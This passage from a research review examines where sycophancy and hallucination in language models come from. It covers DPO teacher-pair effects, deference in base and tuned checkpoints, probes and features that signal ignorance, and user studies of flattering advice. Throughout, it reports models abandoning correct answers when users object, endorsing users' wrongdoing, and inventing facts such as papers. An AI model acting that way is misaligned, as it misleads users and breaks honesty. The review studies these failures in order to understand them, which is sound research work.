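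In nearly half of Olmo 3's preference pairs, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the preferred answer and a small one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote the rejected one. For most of the other pairs, GPT-4.1 judged answers from a pool of 23 models. When Blank and colleagues trained on the two kinds separately, the pairs from the two Qwen models raised capitulation to 38%, and the judged pairs raised it to 21%.

The DPO formula suggests how the writers of the answers, or teachers, could have this effect. Let $p_C(y)$ and $p_R(y)$ be the probabilities of answer $y$ under the teacher that writes the preferred answers and the one that writes the rejected answers. Given one answer from each, in unknown order, the odds that $y_1$ is the preferred one are

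$$\frac{p_C(y_1)\,p_R(y_2)}{p_R(y_1)\,p_C(y_2)}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model with a reward of $\log(p_C(y)/p_R(y))$. Putting that reward into the closed-form solution gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The student therefore learns to do more of whatever the preferred teacher does more often than the rejected one, even if no rater would want it. Qwen3-32B capitulated 13.6% of the time and Qwen3-0.6B 0.6%. If the formula applied directly to conversations in which a user objects, with $\beta = 2$ it would raise a student's capitulation rate from 12.5% to 42%. Swapping the teachers would instead lower the rate to 3%.

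When Blank and colleagues swapped the teachers, capitulation fell from 35% with the original order (38% in their detailed results) to 0.6%. The swap also lowered the model's accuracy on the full set of questions to 39%, compared with 56% after instruction tuning, partly because a fifth of its replies contained no readable answer. When the user named a wrong alternative, the model still capitulated 82% of the time.

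The team trained 15 students in all, each with a different pair of teachers. The logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' capitulation rates explained 76% of the variation among the students. But some of the pairs don't fit:

| Preferred teacher (capitulation) | Rejected teacher (capitulation) | Student's capitulation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | 0.6% |
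| OLMo-2-7B (46.4%) | OLMo-2-32B (27.1%) | 17.9% |
| OLMo-2-32B (27.1%) | OLMo-2-7B (46.4%) | 11.9% |
| Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | 6.6% |

The OLMo-2 pairs support the explanation, because the smaller and weaker model capitulated more and preferring its answers made the student capitulate more. The Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-4B pairs count against it, because preferring the model that capitulated slightly less doubled the student's capitulation, and reversing the preference halved it. From these pairs, the student may have learned another difference between strong and weak models, such as readiness to revise an answer on request.

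Individual training examples do not show what signal produces sycophancy. Only 4% of Olmo 3's preference pairs had more than one turn. Just 11 of those involved a user correcting a fact, and none showed the model wrongly giving in. About 6% of both preferred and rejected answers agreed with the user's stance, according to a language model that judged all the pairs. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false claim, that answer was preferred just 11% of the time. The pairs therefore don't fit Shapira and colleagues' theory of amplification, in which training strengthens a preference for agreement already present in the comparisons.

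Removing the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible did not reduce capitulation either. Training on random samples of the Qwen pairs raised it gradually, to 14% with 10,000 pairs, 27% with 50,000 and 33% with 100,000.

Training on the contrast between answers increased capitulation more than training on the preferred answers alone. Capitulation rose to 21% when the team used only the preferred answers as examples to imitate, and to between 32% and 45% with six other methods that learn from both preferred and rejected answers. This is another reason to doubt that the volume of instruction data shows where sycophancy comes from.

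### How hard a claim pushes and how firmly a model resists

A model changes its answer only if the user's claim outweighs the model's preference for the answer it already has. A checkpoint may therefore change its answers less often than an earlier one and still give the user's claims more weight. Yao and colleagues measured the two separately. Let $p_0$ be the model's probabilities for a plain question and $p_s$ its probabilities after a suggestion. If the model's own answer is $\hat a$ and the suggested answer is $x$, then

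$$\text{gap}_0 = \log\frac{p_0(\hat a)}{p_0(x)}, \qquad \text{push} = \text{gap}_0 - \log\frac{p_s(\hat a)}{p_s(x)}$$

The gap is how far the model's own answer leads $x$, and the push is how much the suggestion reduces that lead. The model can switch to $x$ only if the push is at least as large as the gap.

Suppose a base model asked for the capital of Australia gives Canberra a probability of 60% and Sydney 30%, a gap of 0.7 in natural log-probability. After tuning, the probabilities are 95% and 1%, a gap of 4.6. If a user says "I think it's Sydney" and this shifts the gap towards Sydney by 1 in the base model and by 3 in the tuned model, only the base model changes its answer. Counting changed answers therefore makes the tuned model look less sycophantic, although the user's claim shifted its gap three times as far.

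One study ran multiple-choice tests on 13 checkpoints from five open model lineages, with 7 or 8 billion parameters each. Training after the base stage widened the typical gap between a model's top answer and the runner-up by a factor of 2 to 20. Every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt and gave some sources more weight than others, such as a professor over a stranger who is usually wrong. The study compared ten such pairs of claims on four datasets in each lineage. In 196 of 200 cases, the same claim had more influence in the base model and its released descendants.

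Not all of this deference is sycophancy. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" doesn't endorse B, but it had at least half the effect of a professor saying that the answer was B. In base models, the user's opinion added only about one unit of log-odds to the effect of this mention.

Conversations gave a different result. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the three base models that could be tested mostly kept their answers. Every tuned checkpoint abandoned correct answers more often than its base model did at the same level of certainty. Even on the fifth of questions where they were most certain, the released models abandoned between 6% and 52% of correct answers. In Tülu 3, the rate of abandoning correct answers was highest after instruction tuning and fell with DPO, whereas in OLMo-2 it rose at every stage.

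Naming an alternative had a stronger effect. When the user replied "I think the answer is B", the tuned models changed their answers on 61% to 100% of questions. OLMo-2 changed all of its most certain answers. Qwen2.5 Instruct was the exception, changing nearly all of its least certain answers but only about a quarter of its most certain ones. A model can therefore go through all the usual training stages and still be less likely to change the answers it is more certain of.

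These results explain part of the early conflict. Perez and Wei tested whether models agree with a view stated in the prompt, and Yao and colleagues find this agreement in base models too. Other studies measured whether assistants gave in when challenged.

### Sycophancy before the end of pretraining

Base models are hard to test in conversation, because they may change an answer for no particular reason. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, control for this at 741 checkpoints from 30 open model lineages, 504 of them from pretraining. In their test, the model reads a short moral account, such as one about a person who puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. The researchers write the model's first verdict themselves, "wrong" in one run and "acceptable" in another. The user then disagrees, or makes a neutral remark about having looked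 at the question again. Capitulation is the difference between the two:

$$S = P(\text{change} \mid \text{user disagrees}) - P(\text{change} \mid \text{neutral remark})$$

At the end of its first stage of pretraining, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 abandoned the planted verdict 46% of the time after a neutral remark. Without this control, all those changes would look like capitulation. But because the researchers plant both verdicts, a change can also be a correction, so the test measures how easily a model yields, not how often it yields wrongly.

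Sycophancy appears at different stages of training in different models. Olmo 3's capitulation to a stated opinion rose from 24 to 59 points within the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, when its developers introduced instruction data. Its capitulation to bare challenges rose from about zero to 17 points over the next 2,000 steps. In the 8-billion-parameter Apertus, capitulation stayed low through pretraining and rose from 10 to 27 points with instruction tuning. K2-Horizon capitulated from its earliest published checkpoint. Across 29 lineages, capitulation changed by a median of 11 points, up or down, between the base and final models.

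The Olmo 3 result suggests, but doesn't prove, that a base model can learn to capitulate from assistant-style text before anyone tunes it as an assistant. Other features of the training changed at the same time, and the model may also have learned how conversations work. Over the same period, the rate at which it changed its verdict after neutral remarks fell from 46% to 22%.

Huang and Cai also examined which questions make a model yield. Hermes-3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct come from the same base model, but on the peanut story, disagreement raised Hermes-3's probability of changing its verdict from 12% to 94%, and Llama 3.1 Instruct's only from 49% to 60%. They also tried to predict how strongly opinions would move the final Tülu 3 on each question, starting from its answers without pressure. Adding the base model's pattern of yielding removed 3% of the remaining error, while adding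 the instruction-tuned checkpoint's removed 44% and the DPO checkpoint's 85%. The most predictive related model from the same base removed only 19%.

Preference training can therefore change which users a model misleads even when the average hardly moves. Stage-by-stage averages, including those of Yang and colleagues, can't show this.

### Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 compared

The studies overlap most on Olmo 3 and Tülu 3. In the table below, the figures for bare objections and named wrong answers come from Blank and colleagues, and those for rebuttals with arguments come from Yang and colleagues. The figures for planted verdicts come from a version of Huang and Cai's test that uses factual claims, and show the percentage-point increase over a neutral remark.

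| Pressure | Model | Base | Instruction-tuned | After DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare objection | Olmo 3 | – | 12.5% | 31.6% | 33.0% |
| Bare objection | Tülu 3 | – | 11.4% | 7.0% | 5.3% |
| Named wrong answer | Olmo 3 | – | 97.5% | 96.7% | 94.5% |
| Named wrong answer | Tülu 3 | – | 71.4% | 61.2% | 65.7% |
| Rebuttals with arguments | Olmo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Rebuttals with arguments | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
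| Opinion against planted verdict | Olmo 3 | 39 | – | – | 50 |
| Opinion against planted verdict | Tülu 3 | 6 | – | – | 12 |

The kind of pressure applied largely explains the conflicting findings on Olmo 3. DPO more than doubled capitulation to bare objections, but it could hardly raise capitulation to a named wrong answer because the instruction-tuned model already gave way 97.5% of the time. SycEval's rebuttals often include arguments for a different answer, so a small change there is unsurprising. Blank and colleagues set the named-answer results aside because these results left the ranking of the models mostly unchanged, but they matter a great deal for determining where capitulation begins.

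Yang and colleagues, Blank and colleagues, and Yao and colleagues all found that Tülu 3 capitulated less after DPO. But when Blank and colleagues replaced its preference answers with answers from the two Qwen models, capitulation to bare objections rose to 27%, while capitulation to a named wrong answer fell to 60%. The effect of preference training therefore depends on both the preference pairs and the form of sycophancy.

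The high SycEval scores of base models also contradict this less than they seem to. In the tests by Yao and colleagues, Tülu 3's base model, Llama 3.1, mostly kept its answer when the user simply objected, but switched about half the time when the user named an answer, which is not far from its 59% on SycEval. SycEval also has no neutral remark for comparison, so some of the changes it counts may have had little to do with the user. On planted factual verdicts, disagreement added only 6 points for the same model.

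Separating bare objections from named answers leaves two conflicts unexplained. Yao and colleagues cite work by Genadi and colleagues (2026) in which base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters gave way to a bare objection about half the time. Perez and nostalgebraist also disagree, even though they used the same kind of question. The newer base models that Yang and colleagues tested sided with the user on 71% to 72% of those questions, so OpenAI's early base models look like the exception. Differences in training text are the most plausible reason, but outsiders can't check this for the older models.

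### A training run that could settle the rest

None of these studies can show whether a base model would be sycophantic if its training data contained no examples of AI assistants. They also can't separate the effect of instruction tuning from the tendencies of the models that wrote the examples, or the effect of raters' preferences from a difference in quality between teachers. A single set of training runs could address all three questions.

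Researchers would start with two base models of the same size, both pretrained on the same text from before chat assistants became common, with no instruction data. One model would then go through midtraining that includes instruction data, while the other would train on an equal amount of ordinary text from that earlier period. Researchers would then instruction-tune three copies of each model on the same prompts. The answers would come from people for the first copy, from an assistant that often capitulates for the second, and from an equally accurate assistant that rarely capitulates for the third.

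Each of these six models would then go through four versions of preference training, with the same number of pairs:

- answers from a strong and a weak teacher that capitulate equally often
- answers from two equally capable teachers, with the one that capitulates more always preferred
- answers from the model itself, with people choosing between them
- the same answers with the choices assigned at random

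This would produce 24 final models. Repeating the runs with different random seeds would show how much the results vary by chance. The researchers would test every checkpoint with opinions, claims in the prompt, bare objections, named wrong answers and neutral remarks. They would compare models at equal certainty, and would also test longer conversations and open-ended advice, which multiple-choice tests miss.

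If the base model trained without assistant text already sided with users, ordinary text would be enough to produce that form of sycophancy. If the copies trained on a capitulating assistant's answers capitulated but those trained on human-written answers did not, the cause would be the teacher's answers and not instruction tuning as such. If pairs from teachers that capitulate equally often still raised capitulation, the gap in quality would be responsible, and matching teachers for sycophancy, as Blank and colleagues recommend, would not be enough. If human choices raised agreement more than random ones did, raters' preferences would be a separate cause.

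## Whether models can tell what they do not know

Two of the explanations of hallucination, one based on example answers and the other on right-or-wrong scoring, assume that a model could do better with a different training signal. This is possible only if the model's internal state differs between questions it can answer and questions it can't. If it does, training can teach the model to use that difference to decide when to say "I don't know", and confident fabrication is a fault of the signal. Otherwise, penalizing errors can only make the model answer less often, regardless of whether it would have been right.

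Researchers often measure such a difference by its AUROC, the chance that a score taken from the model is higher for a random right answer than for a random wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Suppose a model's best guess is right on 60 of 100 questions. A right answer earns one point and an abstention none. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, the highest totals the model can expect are:

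| Internal sign of ignorance | Error costs 1 point | Error costs 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect (AUROC 1) | 60 | 60 |
| Fair (AUROC 0.8) | 34 | 16 |
| None (AUROC 0.5) | 20 | 0 |

With a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer and no sign of which answers are right, the model scores best by never answering. With the fair sign, it answers about 35 questions and gets 5 wrong, but it withholds about 30 answers that would have been right.

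A model can be poorly calibrated and still give confidence scores that help separate right answers from wrong ones. For example, it might report 99% confidence on questions it answers correctly 90% of the time, and 95% confidence on questions it answers correctly 30% of the time. A developer who knows this can separate the two groups with a confidence threshold of 97%.

### Predicting right and wrong answers

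In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic's base models, with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. The largest were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. When the team replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell sharply, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely. Ordinary multiple choice only requires a model to compare the options, so good calibration there doesn't show that it can judge a single answer on its own.

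The team therefore had the models judge their own answers. A model answered a question, then received the question with its answer and chose between "True" and "False". When the largest model gave "True" a probability above 50%, the answer was much more likely to be right than its answers in general. The probabilities stayed close to 50% without worked examples in the prompt, but were reasonably well calibrated with 20 examples. Showing the model five of its own attempts at the question also helped, though less for programs and worked mathematics than for short answers.

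In a third test, the model had to predict success from the question alone. Kadavath and colleagues had each model answer every trivia question 30 times, then trained it to predict the share of right answers. The table gives the AUROC for the largest model after training on trivia only, and after training on the first four kinds of question:

| Test questions | Trained on trivia | Trained on four kinds |
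|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| School mathematics | 0.624 | 0.752 |

The predictions also changed with the information in the prompt. The largest model predicted an 18% chance that it knew which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013. The prediction rose to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame, although the training had included no such articles.

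A model can learn to predict its own errors quite well on familiar kinds of question. This ability carries over only partly to new kinds. On story completion, the model trained on trivia predicted a low chance of answering correctly for nearly every question. Training on more kinds of question improved predictions even on school mathematics, which was in neither training set.

### Calibration before and after later training

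The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) suggests that post-training can damage a model's ability to tell what it does not know. OpenAI compared the model's confidence in each option with how often that option was right, on part of a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The average gap was 0.7 percentage points for the pretrained model and 7.4 points after post-training.

A larger gap doesn't have to mean that the model has lost the information. Kadavath and colleagues found that a model trained with RLHF also looked badly calibrated, but that adjusting a single number, the temperature $T$, largely fixed this on three different tests. The adjustment raises each option's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales:

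$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

At $T = 2.5$, the value the team used, probabilities of 95% and 5% become 76% and 24%. Adjusting the temperature never changes the order of the options. RLHF had mostly exaggerated the differences between options in that model. The team warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that no temperature can correct.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) extends the comparison to open-ended answers by grouping answers with the same meaning. Base models were well calibrated in this sense, even those with a billion parameters or fewer. In one family built on Mistral 7B, the base and instruction-tuned versions were better calibrated than the version also trained with DPO, which was significantly miscalibrated. The paper's explanation is that pretraining and instruction tuning reward a model for matching the true frequencies,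 whereas DPO doesn't.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found an extreme case of a model whose probabilities contained information missing from its answers. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, they asked a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. The model answered "YES" every time, although only half the conclusions were valid. Yet the gap between its log-probabilities for "YES" and "NO" was usually larger for valid conclusions, with an AUROC of 0.887. Moving the threshold for "YES" raised accuracy from 50% to 81%, and putting four worked examples in the prompt raised it to 82%.

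A probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations, did better still, at 0.964. But for the 8-billion-parameter version, the probe added little, reaching 0.989 against 0.980 for the output probabilities. Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier work called hidden knowledge is already in the output probabilities. That conclusion is less secure for factual questions, since their main test used logic. Gekhman and colleagues (2025), whom they cite, found a 40% relative gap between internal and output knowledge on factual questions.

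Neither a temperature nor a threshold can separate right answers from wrong ones when both have the same confidence. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that when GPT-3.5 gave an answer to a medical licensing question a probability of about 0.96, it was right only 55% of the time. Rescaling the 0.96 to 0.55 would make the confidence accurate but wouldn't show which answers were wrong. GPT-4 was right 93% of the time at the same confidence, so this failure shrank considerably within one generation of models.

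### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

Other researchers have looked for the sign directly inside models. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's internal activations down into a small number of active features, many of which correspond to recognizable concepts. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) applied this tool to Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, asking the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

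Some features were active almost only on known entities and others almost only on unknown ones, across all four entity types. One of the "unknown" features responded to the made-up player Wilson Brown and to the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

The team found these features in the base model, then changed them in the chat version. When they amplified the "unknown" feature in the smaller model, it refused to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities. When they removed the feature's direction from the model's weights, refusals fell sharply. Without any changes, the model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, but it made up an answer when the team amplified the "known" feature. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma and in Llama 3.1.

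This is good evidence that pretraining produces a sign of ignorance and that later training can connect it to refusals. Google had included examples of refusals in Gemma 2's tuning data for this purpose. But the amplification was about twice the size of the model's ordinary activations, so the experiment shows more about what the feature can do than about how much it normally affects the model's behavior.

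The sign also had little effect on the model's reports about itself. When asked "Are you sure you know" a given player or film, the smaller model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones, and amplifying either feature only shifted its answer. A separate feature, active on text about undisclosed or uncertain facts, predicted errors in an earlier Gemma chat model with an AUROC of 0.73. This test covered questions that the model had not refused, so it answered despite having some internal signal of its errors.

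Anthropic found a similar mechanism in a commercial assistant, Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) built an approximate copy of the model from 30 million features and traced how those features influenced each other. They tested the results by changing features in the real model. A group of "can't answer" features seems to be active by default whenever a user asks a question. Features for familiar names and known answers suppress them.

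The model declined to say which sport Michael Batkin, an unknown name, plays, but answered "Basketball" for Michael Jordan. When researchers activated the "known answer" features in the Batkin prompt, the model named a seemingly random sport. When they suppressed those features in the Jordan prompt, it sometimes gave replies such as "Underspecified".

The same mechanism can fail when the model recognizes a name but lacks the fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one he did not write. Several of the "known" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline. For Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study, those features were inactive and the model declined without any intervention.

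This may help explain invented references, which the singleton-rate bound does not account for. A model can be very familiar with a researcher without having learned which papers they wrote, and that familiarity turns off the refusal when the model should refuse. But this is one worked example. Lindsey and colleagues also report that activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model refuse the Jordan question, and that their changes had to be large. They think they have found only part of the mechanism.

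### The proof that hallucination is inevitable

Some theorists argue that no sign of a model's ignorance could ever be good enough. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, define a world by a function $f$ that gives the one correct output $f(s)$ for every possible input $s$. A model hallucinates if, no matter how many examples it has trained on, its output differs from $f(s)$ for some input $s$.

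The proof uses diagonalization, a method from set theory. List every model in a given class, at every stage of its training, as $h_0, h_1, h_2, \dots$, and list all possible inputs as $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$. Then choose the truth so that

$$f(s_i) \ne h_i(s_i) \quad \text{for every } i$$

The first model gives a wrong answer on the first input, the second on the second, and so on, so every model in the list errs on at least one input. If $f(s_i)$ instead differs from the outputs of all the models up to $h_i$, each model errs on infinitely many inputs. The same argument applies to any single model that a computer can run.

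The conclusion depends on counting every departure from $f$ as a hallucination, including "I don't know". A program that gives the capitals of ten countries from a table and replies "I don't know" to everything else never states a falsehood, but by this definition it hallucinates on almost every question. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that a model may refuse any number of questions before answering one. They claim that once it answers a question from outside its training data, the answer is false in some possible world.

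The theorem is much weaker than the paper's title suggests. It shows that for every model there is some possible set of facts that would make it hallucinate, but not that the actual facts do so, or how often. It also doesn't cover errors on problems within a model's computing ability, as Xu and colleagues note, and looking up a birthday is such a problem. In reply, *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts the result but argues that hallucinations can still be extremely rare. The theorem rules out a general-purpose model that never hallucinates, but a model that sometimes hallucinates can still have a useful sign of what it doesn't know.

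### Self-knowledge or a sense of difficulty

A model that predicts its own errors may only have learned which questions are hard for every model. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different text, using trivia questions that only one of them got right. Model A's average estimate of its chance of answering correctly was 46% on the questions only it could answer and 41% on those only model B could answer. Model B's estimates were 48% on the questions only it could answer and 41% on those only model A could answer. Each model therefore had some knowledge of its own abilities, but this raised its estimates by only 5 to 7 points.

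*Knowing Without Naming* (2026) finds the same problem with probes. Across eight settings, asking a model whether its own answer was true predicted failures with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.84, compared with 0.58 to 0.72 for a probe of its internal activations. The failure rate of five other models on the same item was a better predictor than either, at 0.86 to 0.93. The paper concludes that the probe mostly detects difficulty shared across models.

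Two other studies compared internal activations with information available outside the model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that activations improved predictions of correctness by at most 3 percentage points over features of the prompt, a difference within the noise. The paper points out that a model has to compute whether to refuse, but doesn't have to represent whether its answer is correct. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) found that activations gave real but small gains over output signals, between 0.002 and 0.06 in AUROC.

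Difficulty can't fully explain why a model's activations help predict whether its answer is right, though. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), activations from early in the model's reasoning added little to predictions across questions once the baseline included difficulty. But they still helped separate right from wrong answers to the same question, where the difficulty is identical.

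The signal that probes detect often doesn't carry over to new kinds of question. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, found that models encode information about whether their answers are true, but that a classifier trained on one skill didn't generalize to others. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) only partly confirmed earlier probe results and found them hard to extend to model-written text.

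Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) offered a geometric explanation in *Correctness Is a Direction*. They averaged the difference in activations between right and wrong answers to get a direction for correctness. In two of three small models, the directions for science questions, school biology and TruthfulQA were almost at right angles, so a score based on one carried little information about the others. The team later retitled the paper *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, which suggests that they have become more skeptical about hidden knowledge.

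It matters little for training whether the sign is private to the model. If a model's activations reflect how obscure a question is, a penalty for errors can teach it to abstain on obscure questions, even if every other model would fail on them too. Becker and colleagues' tuned model did something like this when it refused mainly the biographies that the ordinary model got wrong. In Kalai and colleagues' experiment, disagreement between two answers to the same question was a usable sign in recent commercial models too.

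The probe results come largely from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Larger models may do better, since self-evaluation improved with size in the experiments by Kadavath and colleagues. When a model invents a career for a person it has never encountered, the training signal is probably at fault, because the model usually has a sign that it does not know the person and could have used it to abstain. When it attributes the wrong paper to a famous researcher, or repeats a misconception it learned in pretraining, that sign may be weak or may wrongly indicate that the model knows the answer. A penalty for errors could still make the model more cautious in these cases, but the model would also withhold many correct answers.

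## Whether people want agreement and long answers

Anyone who calls sycophancy or verbosity an objective mismatch assumes that people want something other than what they rate highly. If people do want agreement and long answers, training on their ratings is working as intended, and the critics are objecting to people's tastes.

"Want" can refer to at least three things: what a person chooses in the moment, what he judges best after reflection, and what is in his interest. Suppose a user skipped a friend's wedding for a football match and asks how to stop the friend sulking. Offered a sympathetic answer and one that suggests apologizing, he may choose the sympathetic one. A month later, with the friend still not speaking to him, he may wish he had read the other. His interest is whatever makes his life go better, perhaps keeping the friendship, even if he never realizes that the advice ended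 it. The sympathetic answer might be better in all three senses if the friend had treated him badly for years.

### Flattering and disapproving advice

The best-known evidence that people choose agreement even when it does them some harm comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which has the same lead author as *Social Sycophancy*. The study first compared 11 models with people. It used 3,027 requests for personal advice that Reddit users or professional columnists had already answered, 2,000 Reddit posts in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about questionable acts, such as pasting a supervisor's signature onto a document. A language model labeled each reply. The main measure was the share of replies that endorsed the user's action, among those that took an explicit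 stance on it.

The paper reports that models endorsed users' actions "49% more often than humans", but the figure is in percentage points. In the preprint's results for the advice requests, people endorsed the user 39% of the time and the models between 77% and 94%, with an average of 87% (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). The models therefore endorsed users 2.2 times as often, a gap of 48 points. The 49 appears to be the average of this gap and the models' rates on the other two sets, 51% and 47%. Only the 48-point gap compares models with people on ordinary questions. The human rate on the Reddit posts is zero because the team chose posts that the community had condemned, and the set of questionable acts had no human answers.

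The measure also leaves out replies that took no explicit stance, which made up between 57% and 86% of each model's answers to the advice requests and more than two thirds of the human ones. When the team counted explicit endorsements as a share of all replies, nine of the 11 models still endorsed users more often than people did.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma from Reddit. One was about a man who shares the news of his wife's pregnancy at his brother's house, three weeks after the brother's wife had a miscarriage. Participants read a reply that either took their side or said they were in the wrong. In the third experiment, they discussed a real conflict from their own past with GPT-4o, which the team had told to treat the user's actions as either justified or unjustified. The table shows how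 much the flattering version changed the average answer on a seven-point scale, compared with the disapproving one:

| Experiment | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma (804 people) | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dilemma, reply said to come from an AI or a person (801 people) | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat (800 people) | +1.04 | −0.49 |

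When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those given the disapproving version apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those given the flattering one. Yet people rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the flattering model 6% to 9% more and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. Telling participants that a reply came from an AI lowered their ratings of it but did not reduce its influence on them.

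These results don't show that people prefer flattery to balanced advice, because nobody was offered balanced advice. In the live chats, one version always sided with the user and the other always condemned them. The team had deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts, in which either side might have a point, so participants may have rated the disapproving version lower for being unfair. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and say that people often read neutral replies as approval.

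Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, had 500 people talk briefly about a personal problem with three unlabeled versions of GPT-4o, one flattering, one neutral and one challenging. Asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the flattering version, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and that it was easier to talk to than the challenging one. They were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

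### More flattery than usual

Other studies compared a flattering assistant with an ordinary one and found little or no gain from flattery. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini: one instructed to put accuracy first, one to flatter mildly, one to flatter strongly, and an ordinary version with no such instructions. After a simulated user repeatedly challenged their answers to TruthfulQA, the accuracy-first version ended with 81.9% correct, the ordinary version with 59.6%, the mildly flattering version with 44.7% and the strongly flattering version with 8.7%.

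They then had 200 people discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four versions. On five-point scales, the ordinary version averaged 4.41 for satisfaction and 4.26 for trust, while the accurate one averaged 3.76 and 3.73. Neither flattering version did significantly better than the ordinary one. Naveed and Fain point out that their instructions changed the tone as well as the amount of agreement, so people may have disliked the accurate version for its tone. The questions were also matters of opinion, which gave participants little chance to notice its greater accuracy.

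*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports a larger test with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision, from investing money to sharing it with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then chatted with an ordinary assistant, chatted with a more flattering one, or had no chat, and then decided. The ordinary assistant was already biased, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning, compared with 77% for the more flattering one.

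People found the more flattering assistant slightly worse. On five-point scales they rated it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable, and they were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though that last difference could be due to chance. These effects are tiny, but they are the opposite of what we would expect if users rewarded ever more flattery.

Chatting with the ordinary assistant brought the decisions of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together than no chat did. With the more flattering assistant, their decisions were about as far apart as without any chat. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that advice from a sycophantic assistant would push such people further apart.

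Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery and discount it. As an invented example, suppose half of all business plans are good, and an assistant praises 95% of the good ones and 60% of the bad ones. The chance that a praised plan is good is then

$$\frac{0.95}{0.95 + 0.60} \approx 61\%$$

A user who knows how freely the assistant gives praise will draw the right conclusion from it. One who thinks it praises only 20% of bad plans will put the chance that a praised plan is good at 83%. If an update raises the real rate to 80%, that chance falls to 54%, but users who haven't noticed will still believe it is 61%. Flattery therefore misleads people when there is more of it than they are used to, or when they are naive about it. Consistent with this, the ordinary assistant moderated people who seldom used AI less than it did others.

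It is unclear how many users discount flattery in this way. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, concluded from three experiments with 3,285 people that users prefer sycophantic chatbots and do not notice the sycophancy. For *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot that either adopted the user's opinion or stayed balanced, and either praised the user or kept a neutral tone. Agreement made the chatbot seem less authentic and lowered trust when combined with praise, but raised both when the tone was neutral. People may therefore discount compliments but fail to notice when a chatbot adopts their opinions, which is subtler and more misleading.

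Users also differ in whether they want agreement. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of online discussions, one user found ChatGPT's agreement annoying and wrote, "I can't trust its evaluation", while others defended it as a legitimate therapeutic technique. In *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), a study of LGBTQ+ people's use of chatbots for advice, some participants complained of a "yes man", while others valued the validation. One who valued it was a trans man who found the search for affirmation long, disheartening and sometimes transphobic.

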